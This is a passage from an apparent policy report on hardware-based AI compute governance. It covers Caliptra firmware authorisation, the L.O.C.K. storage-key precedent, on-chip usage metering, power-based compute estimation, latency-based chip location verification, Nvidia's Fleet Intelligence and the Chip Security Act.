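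The owner's signature is a sensible way for a cloud company to prevent unwanted changes, but it also lets an owner block changes that a regulator wants. If a vendor released firmware with a stricter limit, an owner who had burned in their own key could decline to sign it and keep running the old version. CHIPS Alliance also concedes that an attacker with physical access can "trivially nullify" any update or recovery function, wherever the designer puts it.

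An anti-rollback counter, a minimum version number stored in fuses, keeps Caliptra from starting old firmware. The SoC manifest has its own counter, so a chip maker can also retire an old list of approved images.

The counters for Caliptra's firmware must support at least 64 steps, and CHIPS Alliance expects users to advance them sparingly. Someone who retired a version every month would use up 64 steps in a little over five years, so there are enough for serious security holes but too few for routine control. Advancing a counter also requires burning a fuse on each chip. CHIPS Alliance requires the SoC to authorise such changes in the field, to stop vandals from disabling machines, but leaves the method to the designer. A vendor could raise the minimum firmware version before a chip ships, but would find it harder to do so once the chip is in an uncooperative owner's datacenter.

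Debug access can bypass all of these checks. Engineers need it to diagnose faulty chips, and it can let them halt Caliptra's processor and read its internal registers. Version 2.0 therefore adds authenticated debug unlock. During manufacturing, the engineer must present a secret token whose digest the factory has stored in fuses. Chips in production follow a separate procedure, for which the main specification refers designers to the subsystem's hardware specification, CHIPS Alliance (2025). Designers can decide what each level of debug access opens in the rest of their chip.

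An unlocked chip has no attestation keys, and only a cold boot returns it to the locked state. But an owner who obtained the means to unlock an accelerator might still be able to use it, depending on how the designer handled debug access outside Caliptra.

### A precedent for extension: releasing a storage key

OCP L.O.C.K. is the best evidence that engineers can extend Caliptra to control something outside the start-up process. It uses Caliptra to control the encryption keys in a storage drive. Huffman and Prewitt (2024) introduced the project in August 2024 as "scoped specifically to storage devices". Microsoft developed it with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, and it is part of Caliptra 2.1.

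Cloud companies normally destroy old drives because they don't trust the drives to erase customers' data. A self-encrypting drive has an engine that encrypts all data as it is written and decrypts it as it is read, at full speed. Erasing the engine's encryption key, called the media key, makes the data unreadable. But ordinary drive firmware handles that key, so a bug might leak it or leave a copy behind. The L.O.C.K. specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) makes Caliptra the only component that can read media keys and load them into the engine. The drive's firmware can still request that Caliptra load or remove a key.

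Caliptra can recover an existing media key only if it has all the inputs to which that key is bound.

| Input | Where it comes from | How someone can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | The drive's firmware, which may protect it with the user's PIN | Withhold the PIN |
| Multi-party keys (any number, including none) | Stored in encrypted form, which outside parties unlock with access keys | Withhold an access key |
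| Soft epoch key | The drive's flash memory | Erase it |
| Hard epoch key | A seed in fuses, combined with the unique device secret | Burn every bit of the seed |

Caliptra combines the inputs with a key derivation function, the same kind of tool that produces its identity keys. In outline:

S = KDF(epoch keys, data key, multi-party keys)

The drive stores its media key encrypted, and S decrypts it. In a variant, Caliptra derives the media key directly from S. If an input is missing or wrong, S will be different and won't yield the right media key. This is harder to bypass than a program that checks a list of conditions and returns yes or no, because forcing a yes result would not give an attacker the key.

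The multi-party keys come closest to what a regulator would want. An outside party obtains a public key from the drive, with certificates that lead back to Caliptra's identity. The party checks the certificates, encrypts its access key with the public key, and sends the result through the server, which can't read it. At every cold reset, Caliptra generates new key pairs and discards the key that protects the unlocked copies. The party's consent therefore lasts only until the power goes off, and nobody can renew it by replaying an old message. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026) standardises this multi-party authorisation for storage devices.

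L.O.C.K. needed changes in hardware, although Caliptra already had a key vault and cryptographic circuits.

- **Key-vault rules.** Eight slots of the vault are reserved for L.O.C.K., and circuits restrict what firmware can do with the keys in them. In the cipher mode that protects stored media keys, encryption and decryption look the same to the hardware, so compromised firmware could have asked for "encryption" and received the plaintext key. The designers added an inner layer in a different mode. There the circuits can recognise a decryption, and they always send its result to the vault.
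- **A strap pin.** The chip's designer ties this input to a fixed level, and software can't change it. Without it, L.O.C.K. stays off.
- **Fused seeds.** The chip has between 4 and 16 slots for the seed of the hard epoch key. Each slot allows one permanent erasure.
- **A path to the engine.** Caliptra's hardware copies the media key from the vault straight to the encryption engine, at an address that nobody can change until the next cold boot. CHIPS Alliance lists a new data-transfer feature for L.O.C.K. among the hardware changes in version 2.1.

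In the main specification, Caliptra's responsibility ends when it writes the key to that address, and the SoC's owner must protect the key from then on. The drive maker must ensure that no other component can load keys in production and that the engine loses its keys when the power goes off. CHIPS Alliance expects an outside security review of each product's integration, and GO-bit wiring would need a similar check.

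Caliptra also doesn't control how much the engine uses a key. A storage standard limits each media key to 2<sup>44</sup> blocks of 128 bits, or 256 tebibytes of data. CHIPS Alliance lists enforcing this limit as a non-goal and assigns it to the drive's firmware. When discussing another key limit, it notes that a lasting counter would be difficult to implement in Caliptra because Caliptra has no direct access to rewritable storage. So Caliptra can't readily enforce a quota, even in a design that gives it control over a data-path function.

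The precedent's pace is encouraging. The companies introduced the project publicly in August 2024 and published its version 1.0 specification in September 2025, though Caliptra's firmware for it did not yet exist then. Google and Microsoft, two of the largest buyers of drives, had committed to using it in their storage products.

Accelerators are harder to control this way. Huffman and Prewitt marked the encryption engine in their diagram as "existing", and an encryption engine can't work without a key, so Caliptra only had to become the sole source of that key. The circuits that multiply matrices in an accelerator need no secret, so Caliptra has nothing to withhold from them. A designer would have to make the compute cores depend on a signal or key they don't otherwise need.

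The owners' interests differ too. A drive's owner wants L.O.C.K. to work because it protects their data from thieves. L.O.C.K.'s threat model even includes states that steal a drive and take it apart, but once the owner has erased the hard epoch key, the drive no longer contains what the thief needs. A licensed accelerator, by contrast, would have to keep working while in the hands of the person trying to defeat its licensing.

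### Approved code and unrestricted use

A GO bit authorises code, while most AI governance proposals concern use, meaning what an accelerator computes, for how long, where and for whom. The two are easy to confuse because refusing unapproved firmware sounds like having control over the chip.

The manifest lists firmware images, not the customer's training program, which arrives later as data that the approved firmware loads and runs. Caliptra hashes that program only if other software requests it. The same firmware, with the same hash and GO bit, can run a weather forecast or train a frontier model, on one accelerator or in a cluster of many thousands, in any country.

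Approval doesn't expire either. The header of Caliptra's firmware can contain a start date and an end date, but Caliptra only copies them into the certificates it issues. The ROM doesn't compare the dates with a clock when it checks the firmware, so a verifier may reject the certificate after the end date while the chip continues to boot the firmware. The certificate for the chip's permanent identity is valid until the end of 9999.

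Firmware authorisation can still support a rule about use if the approved firmware contains the rule. A regulator could require an accelerator vendor to sign only manifests whose images include a usage meter or a speed limit. If the designer had connected the GO wires properly, Caliptra would stop firmware without the meter from starting, even if the owner wanted to run it. A matching hash would not show that the meter worked.

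## Usage metering

Firmware authorisation can ensure that an accelerator runs code containing a usage meter. Somebody still has to decide what the meter counts, protect the count from the chip's owner, and combine the counts from thousands of chips, which is at least as hard as protecting the count.

### What to count

Arithmetic operations are the obvious thing to meter because laws on AI set their thresholds in operations. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest metering memory traffic, data sent off the chip, total instructions, and use of the tensor cores (the circuits in an Nvidia GPU that multiply matrices). Clock cycles and energy are simpler to record.

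| Quantity | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles or hours in use | How much chip time did the owner spend? | A core uses up cycles while it waits for data. |
| Arithmetic operations | How close did the work come to a legal threshold? | Training a model and running a finished one use the same operations. |
| Memory traffic | What kind of work was it? | The owner can add pointless traffic. |
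| Energy | Is the reported amount of work plausible? | The energy per operation varies with the software and the number format. |
| Traffic between chips | Did the chip work as part of a cluster? | Some training methods need much less of it than others. |

Memory traffic is most useful when combined with a count of arithmetic operations, because the ratio between them helps distinguish training from text generation. A chip that generates text repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory and does relatively little arithmetic on each, whereas training usually does more arithmetic per byte. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review that rates 20 governance mechanisms for feasibility, mentions another ratio, the share of multiply-and-add operations among all instructions, which is distinctive in AI work. An owner who knows which ratio the regulator uses can change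 it by running extra work.

Even an exact count of operations might not match the figure in a law. Developers normally calculate training compute from the dimensions of the model. For example, multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes *mnk* multiplications and about as many additions, so it counts as 2*mnk* operations. A circuit on the chip would instead count every operation the chip performed, including failed attempts and calculations that the software repeated to save memory. Regulators would also have to decide whether an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one.

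### From one chip to a training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. The developer's chips are rated at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly the figure for an H100 doing 16-bit matrix arithmetic, and average 40% of that.

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds

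That is about 69 million chip-hours, or 289 days on 10,000 chips. The same cluster would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 29 days. If the work is spread evenly and each chip draws 700 watts throughout, the meters would record the following.

| Quantity | Each chip | All 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use | 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds | 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds |
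| Arithmetic operations | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Energy | 4,900 kWh | 49 million kWh |

A regulator who knew only the time in use could multiply it by the rated speed and get 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This is a safe upper limit, but it is two and a half times the true figure, and a developer with a smaller run might object to being treated as over the threshold.

The count on one chip can't show that a training run took place. A chip could also reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations by answering chatbot queries for 289 days or by working on several unrelated jobs. Looking for chips with unusually high counts wouldn't help either, because the same run on 100,000 chips takes 29 days and each chip records only 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

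The regulator therefore needs to know which counts belong to the same run. Each log entry would have to contain the chip's identity, the meter readings at the start and end of a job, and something that links the job to others in the same run. A job name from the developer isn't enough, because the developer can give one run two names. The chips could record which other chips they exchanged data with, but a developer can pause a run, save the weights to a file and continue on chips that never communicate with the first group.

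An inspector could use the weights to link one job to another. Ansari describes a 2023 proposal by Shavit in which firmware on the chip periodically saves a snapshot of the weights and computes its hash. If one job starts with the weights that another job ended with, the hashes match and the inspector can add the two counts. But a slight change to a single weight between jobs would produce an unrelated hash, so an inspector who suspected this would need to compare the snapshots, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

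Developers might also omit chips from their logs. If the developer in the example submitted logs from only 6,000 of its 10,000 chips, every signature would still be valid, but the run would appear to have used 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting and argue that an auditor has to know how the cluster was configured and which devices it included.

An alternative is to account for all of a data centre's chip time, regardless of which run used it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that data centres keep a registry of what their chips do. Verifiers check the entries, for instance by re-running parts of the declared work, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The re-running would have to happen in a data centre that both sides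 trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart admit is "a tall order".

Under this approach, the operator of a data centre with 10,000 chips must account for more than 90% of its chip-hours over 289 days to rule out a secret run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The data centre has 69 million chip-hours available in that time, and the run would need 6.9 million of them at 40% utilisation. Ten such data centres with 9% unaccounted for in each would together have room for a run of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to cheat would spread its training in this way, and they conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

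A trustworthy meter on each chip would make this accounting easier even if it couldn't identify a run. It would give the total number of operations, and the verifier could subtract those used by declared jobs to see how many were unaccounted for.

### From the counter to Caliptra's signature

Accelerators already contain performance counters, and Caliptra can already sign a value that other software supplies. A simple design would connect the two.

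1. A circuit beside each compute core adds to a register whenever the core finishes, for example, a matrix instruction.
2. The accelerator's firmware reads these registers at intervals, adds up the cores' counts and converts them into operations.
3. The firmware writes the total into a numbered record and sends the record's hash to Caliptra, which extends one of its measurement registers with it.
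4. A verifier asks Caliptra for a signed report and checks the records against it, as it would check the event log from start-up.

Caliptra has no part in the counting, so it would sign a wrong total from the first two steps like any other.

The most direct attack is to reset the counter between two readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the H100 has no sealed logging and that a privileged host, meaning the software in charge of the server, can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Checking the firmware's signature doesn't prevent this if the approved firmware accepts a reset command. The designer would have to give the meter a counter the host can't reset, or the vendor would have to write firmware that rejects the command.

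Counters can also undercount work without any attack. At the example's rate of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a 64-bit register that counted single operations would overflow to zero after about 13 hours. Counting in units of a trillion operations avoids this, since each chip's total for the whole run is then only 10<sup>10</sup>. A counter meant for debugging may run only when somebody switches it on, but a governance meter would have to run all the time.

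An attacker must control the firmware to misreport usage. If he hijacks it after start-up, he can send Caliptra any total. He can't remove earlier records, but he can stop sending new ones. A missing sequence number would reveal a gap between records, but not records missing from the end.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that secure meters and a simple signing module might be enough to count operations, without a larger protected environment on the chip. Caliptra could be the signing module, but accelerators lack the secure meter and a protected path from it to the module.

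Metering also conflicts with confidentiality. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that the GPU disables its performance counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. A separate development mode leaves them on. A governance meter could probably avoid most of this leakage by releasing only a daily or monthly total, but Nvidia would have to build that as a separate function.

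### Keeping the total when the power goes off

Caliptra can't keep the usage total itself, because its registers return to zero at a cold reset and it has no direct access to rewritable storage. The total therefore needs protected memory that survives power loss and a rule that its value can only increase.

O'Gara and colleagues compare several ways to preserve the usage total when the power is off. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out. Saving the total every second would take 25 million writes during the example run, while flash cells typically survive between a few thousand and a hundred thousand. Saving it every hour would take only about 7,000 writes, but an owner could avoid adding anything to the saved total by cutting the power 59 minutes after each start.

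One remedy is a capacitor that holds enough charge to copy the latest total into flash as the power fails. Another is to round the total up at every start. If the chip saved its total hourly, it would add an hour's work at full speed, or 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, each time it started. The owner would then gain nothing by cutting the power, but the meter would overcount the usage of an honest owner with an unreliable power supply.

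Flash memory is hard to manufacture on the same chip as an advanced processor, so it would probably be on a separate one. The owner could copy its contents in January and write them back in June. A signature on the stored total wouldn't reveal this, because the January total has a valid signature too. The accelerator therefore needs an internal record that can't be returned to an earlier value.

Fuses meet that need, but O'Gara and colleagues recommend them only for counts that rise slowly, such as the number of licences a chip has used. A coarse count of operations would qualify. At one fuse for every 10<sup>20</sup> operations, the chip in the example would burn a fuse about every three days, or about 630 in five years of continuous work. Flash could hold the finer count, and an owner who restored an old copy could hide at most 10<sup>20</sup> operations. This would be a modest addition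 to a chip's design, but Caliptra doesn't include it.

### Designs for a meter

The best-known evidence that metering could build on existing hardware is a 2024 study of the H100 by Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. As Ansari reports their findings, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over both NVLink (Nvidia's fast link between GPUs) and PCIe (the standard connection to the rest of the server). So the H100 can measure almost everything a regulator might want to know. Kulp and colleagues suggest adapting these counters for governance and adding logic that sets maximum values. Monfared and colleagues object that nobody can trust the readings when the host is hostile, though they do not dispute that the counters exist.

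Ansari distinguishes three designs for an on-chip meter.

- **Many small blocks.** Petrie proposes spreading security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and its own usage allowance. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but they have no common protective enclosure.
- **One guarded processor.** A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. Its designers recommend an open root of trust such as Caliptra as a basis for it. The enclosure is easier to protect, but everything depends on one component, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
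- **Existing counters.** The vendor adapts the performance counters that the chip already has. Ansari considers this the cheapest design and the weakest against an adversary, because the counters are accessible through firmware and Nvidia meant them for debugging.

Ansari would use existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and the guarded processor for international agreements. The adapted counters are closest to what Caliptra can do now, since they require a signature and some storage but no new circuits among the compute cores. Whether a vendor could make them trustworthy with a firmware update depends on how the chip resets them, which outsiders can't check in a closed design.

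Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four grades, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The rating is based on a review of published work, mainly a judgement by Barnett and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms have low technological readiness because no functional prototypes exist. Aarne and colleagues estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, followed by four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A literature review can't rule out unpublished work at a chip company, so it is weaker evidence than a failed attempt to build a meter would be. Still, a vendor with a working governance meter would have good commercial reasons to mention it while governments are debating export controls.

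Recent experiments have tested substitutes for a trusted meter. Monfared and colleagues send a GPU small computing tasks and time the answers, since a GPU busy with other work should answer late. The tasks include a search for an input whose hash falls below a target, a long calculation that can't be split into parallel parts, a large matrix multiplication, and a test of whether data is in the GPU's own memory. Each challenge contains fresh random data, so the owner can't prepare the answer in advance.

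They report that changes in timing can reveal patterns of use even without trusted firmware, but they describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proofs. The method also measures how busy a GPU is during the test, whereas a compute threshold concerns total computation over months. Closer coverage requires more frequent tests, which take power and computing time from the customer's work.

### Counting from outside the chip

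Cloud companies already count chip-hours because they charge for them. Their records also cover the type of accelerator, network layout, bandwidth and power. Ansari rates these records as a currently deployable source. A provider could add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at, say, half of the 69 million in the example, without seeing any code or data. But a customer can divide the work among several providers, and a company that uses its own chips has no billing records.

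Chip-hours don't show whether the customer was training a model. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power, network bandwidth and memory activity. The customers in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who are.

Power is attractive to meter because an inspector can measure it without relying on the chip. At 700 watts each, the 10,000 chips in the example would use 168,000 kWh a day before cooling. That is about 47 times the 3,600 kWh a day that Ansari gives for training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. Such a load would be hard to hide from an electricity meter at the site. But a climate simulation can use as much power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI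 training.

The most useful error rates come from *FLOP Around and Find Out*, an online account of an experiment on two linked Nvidia V100 GPUs, an older datacentre model. It extends *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a test on a small single-board computer. The experimenter ran 88 imitation training jobs, all of which kept the GPUs busy at least 80% of the time, and estimated the number of operations without looking at the code. The basic formula subtracts the energy that went on other things and divides the rest by the energy per operation:

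operations = (*E* − *aM* − *bL* − *ct*) ÷ *e*

Here *E* is the energy used above idle, *M* is the data moved to and from memory, *L* is the data sent over the link between the GPUs, and *t* is the duration. The constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* come from calibration on jobs whose true counts are known. The experimenter calibrated the formula on two thirds of the jobs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

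| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory and link readings | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all the readings | 10.4% |

Adding memory and link readings to the simple formula made it slightly less accurate. This helps inspectors, because power meters are much easier to install than taps on the links between chips. The experimenter then designed jobs to make the estimates inaccurate. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. At that error, a run of 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would appear to be at the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

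This is accurate enough to be useful, because the EU's threshold and the former American one differ by a factor of ten. But the same person designed the estimator and the attacks, in limited time and on two GPUs. A state could probably design better attacks. The power readings also came from Nvidia's software on the machine under test. An inspector would need a separate meter, calibrated for each type of accelerator.

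For a cooperative developer, billing records and power meters could provide a reasonable estimate of usage now, years before on-chip meters are likely to be widespread. Both methods depend on knowing where the chips are, since an inspector can't install a power meter in an undeclared building.

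## Location verification

Verifying a chip's location is the governance function closest to what a root of trust already does. The verifier sends its usual nonce from a landmark, a server in a known place, and times the signed reply. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a much more elaborate security processor for AI chips, but notes that this check would not need it, since a device that can reliably attest to its own identity is enough.

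### What a delay proves

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The challenge has to travel out and the reply has to travel back, so a reply after *t* milliseconds limits the responder's distance *d*, in kilometres:

*d* ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t*

Suppose a buyer declares that an accelerator is in Singapore, and a landmark there receives a signed reply after 2 ms. The responder is within 200 km of the landmark. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because that round trip takes at least 26 ms. It could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia.

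The formula gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance because many things can make a reply late. Cables rarely run straight, routers hold data in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. A reply after 30 ms might come from Shenzhen, or from a building next to the landmark with a congested connection. Congestion therefore weakens the evidence by enlarging the circle around the landmark, but the chip is still somewhere inside it.

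A landmark in Singapore can confirm that a chip is nearby, but it can't show that the chip has left. To show that, the verifier needs the chip to reply quickly to a landmark somewhere else. A chip that answers a server in Hong Kong within 2 ms cannot be in Singapore, but a smuggler has no reason to let it answer.

Sources disagree about whether an owner gains anything by deliberately adding delay. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, list this as a form of evasion, because a roundabout route obscures where the chip is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design document informed by interviews with seven academics, argues that added delay can't defeat the check, since it never makes a chip look closer to a permitted place. Both are right about the physics, but adding delay helps the owner only if the regulator lets inconclusive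 results pass.

The landmark can reduce the effect of ordinary congestion by repeating the measurement and keeping the fastest reply. The design document suggests about 20 attempts. Some delay remains even on a quiet network. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites earlier measurements of about 5 ms of delay from the network's edge, where a computer joins the wider internet. An extra 5 ms in the round trip adds 500 km to the distance limit, so getting a reply in 2 ms requires a nearby landmark, preferably one with a direct connection to the data centre's internet provider.

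Signing time matters for the same reason, and Caliptra's mailbox was not designed to be fast. If a signature takes 10 ms, a chip in the same room as the landmark can prove only that it is within about 1,000 km. The verifier can subtract the signing time, but if it subtracts 10 ms and the owner finds a way to sign in 6 ms, the chip can be 400 km farther away than the verifier calculates.

Radio signals also travel faster than signals in fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a radio or satellite relay from Shenzhen could in theory answer in a little over 17 ms. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed in its calculations.

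### Who is answering

The response time limits only how far away the device holding the signing key can be. An owner who extracted the key from an accelerator could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, which would respond in 2 ms while the accelerator worked in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue for remote location checks.

A badly designed protocol could also mislead the verifier without any theft. Most accelerators can't communicate over a network by themselves, so the server's CPU does it for them. According to the design document, the CPU should only relay messages that the accelerator has signed. In the same design, the chip opens an encrypted connection to each landmark, which then sends a series of timed pings. If the accelerator signs only the opening message and the CPU answers the pings, the timing locates the CPU. The accelerator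 could be in another country, and a delay in signing that one message wouldn't affect the timing. Every timed reply therefore needs a fresh response from the accelerator, which is why slow signing is a problem.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each GPU by its unique manufacturing variations instead of by the key. The method measures these variations by having the GPU's cores race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the cores reach it is the fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the details of the race, so a fingerprint recorded for one challenge can't be reused for the next. Before sale, someone would record each GPU's fingerprints for many seeds, and landmarks would later use those seeds as challenges.

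The test used 24 rented Nvidia H200s, with two seeds and ten runs for each combination. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs identified it every time. These are good results for a first attempt, although telling 24 GPUs apart is much easier than telling 100,000 apart.

Timing is a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a signal can travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back in 26 ms, less than 1% of that time. A decoy in Singapore could forward the seed to the real GPU in Shenzhen and return its answer. If the owner had made the GPU complete the run 1% faster, the answer would arrive on time. Tee and Happel acknowledge that overclocking or a better program could create such a margin. Until someone eliminates that margin, their method can't verify a GPU's location, although it can identify the GPU.

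### Measured accuracy

The delay to one landmark places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and with several landmarks the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Circles based on the speed of light are often too large to be useful, because ordinary internet traffic takes longer than the physical minimum. Researchers therefore calibrate their landmarks by having them ping one another over known distances. The method favoured in the design document fits a curve to these measurements so that about 95% of the observed distances fall below it, then uses the curve to convert a delay into a maximum distance.

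Calibration produces a smaller region but gives up some security. Suppose traffic in an area normally covers 60 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. A reply after 10 ms then suggests a distance of at most 600 km. An owner with a private, direct fibre line could be almost 1,000 km away and still reply in that time. Avellar and Grunewald warn about this use of dark fibre, which is cable that its user controls privately. According to the design document, such an attack is possible but expensive, and secondary checks on the network path might reveal it.

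The published error figures are encouraging, but they come from locating ordinary internet nodes, whose operators had less reason to cheat than a chip smuggler has. According to the design document, Kohls and Diaz achieved a median error below 100 km in Europe in 2022, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 nodes. Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States in 2024 with 450 landmarks. A median of 100 km also means that half the errors were larger.

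An error of 100 km is harmless when checking whether a chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen. It matters much more in Taiwan, about 130 km from mainland China at the nearest point, or in Seoul, about 50 km from North Korea. The design document recommends dense networks of landmarks near such borders, perhaps with authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. The owner would have to install an antenna to receive these signals, because they are too weak to penetrate a data centre's walls.

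Tests on AI chips have so far shown only that the exchange works. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful but "rudimentary" prototype on Nvidia's H100 and give no error figure for it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, so a landmark network might not need its own machines.

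### What has to exist around the chip

The landmark network is probably the easiest part to provide. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald give the same range and add less than $1 million to develop the firmware. Both draw on work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS report, gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. The estimates are hard to reconcile unless the lower one leaves out most of the servers. Even the higher one is small compared with Nvidia's revenue.

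The landmarks also need protection, because anyone who controls one can falsify its timings. The design document proposes a calculation that stays accurate when a fraction of the landmarks are compromised. The calculation works only if different parties run the landmarks or an attacker can't compromise them all at once.

A registry has to connect each chip to an owner and a declared address. Without the registry, measurements from a landmark would show that a genuine chip is near Singapore but not whether it is supposed to be there. Keeping the registry up to date is difficult. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, has records of licences and shipments, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show cumulative shipments, not which chips are in a building today, so owners would have to report resales, moves and scrapped chips.

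Owners must also be required to respond to location checks. A data centre's firewall normally blocks unexpected messages from outside, so the check fails unless the owner lets them in.

The hardest problem is how to interpret a missing reply. A chip in a crate can't reply to a landmark, and investigators have found that smugglers usually divert chips in transit, before installation. A smuggled chip may therefore never reply at all. A registry and a deadline for the first reply would at least draw attention to the missing chip. If BIS knew that 5,000 chips had left for Malaysia in March and that none had replied by June, it would have a good reason to ask where they were.

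But chips also fail to respond for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 a year to faults. Other chips sit in storage as spares, and some data centres deliberately have no outside connection. Treating every unresponsive chip as smuggled would therefore lead to false accusations against many honest owners.

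If a chip doesn't respond, a physical check therefore has to follow. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could ask the owner to send a particular chip to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which would be difficult if the chip were in another country. BIS could also send inspectors, though smugglers have prepared for that. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Attestation would help even without timing the responses, because a dummy can't sign a nonce. An inspector who can switch on a server and challenge its chips doesn't have to rely on stickers.

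### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built a version of this system. In December 2025, TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that estimates a GPU's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia-run servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for data-centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs, and it became part of the company's Fleet Intelligence product.

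TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia made generally available in May 2026. An open-source program on the customer's server collects data without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. The product supports Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It offers cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which is odd because the H100 can also sign attestation reports. For an H100, Nvidia apparently relies on what the program reports, which an owner who controls the server could probably falsify. Ampere, the generation before Hopper, is not on the list of supported GPUs, although Nvidia said in 2025 that it was exploring support for it.

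Nvidia has gradually made the tool less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a November 2026 Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Enrolment remained voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software.

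On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a broader requirement. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, some cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing must use Fleet Intelligence to show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also said that it would check customers' sites after delivery and that the tool covers more than 100,000 datacentre GPUs.

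Nvidia's announcement gave no deadline and did not explain how the company would verify location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalties or enforcement procedure. Nvidia has leverage over established cloud companies because they will want to buy the next generation of chips. It has much less over the shell companies and distributors that Erich Grunewald described to Transformer, which import GPUs legally into a third country, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. Such companies would never install the program. The requirement will be most useful where a real provider has bought more chips than it can account for.

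### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and eight members of the House of Representatives introduced their own version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. Asianet Newsable reported after the vote that manufacturers would also have to tell the government about credible signs of diversion, and that the department would study further safeguards.

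The bill requires techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, as quoted by Avellar and Grunewald, but doesn't prescribe timed pings. Infobae, retelling an article in *MIT Technology Review*, lists three acceptable methods: facility inspections, sworn statements from companies, and systems in which the chip signals its position when it connects. This flexibility is sensible for data centres with no internet connection. But if the Commerce Department accepted sworn statements widely, exporters could comply without any technical check.

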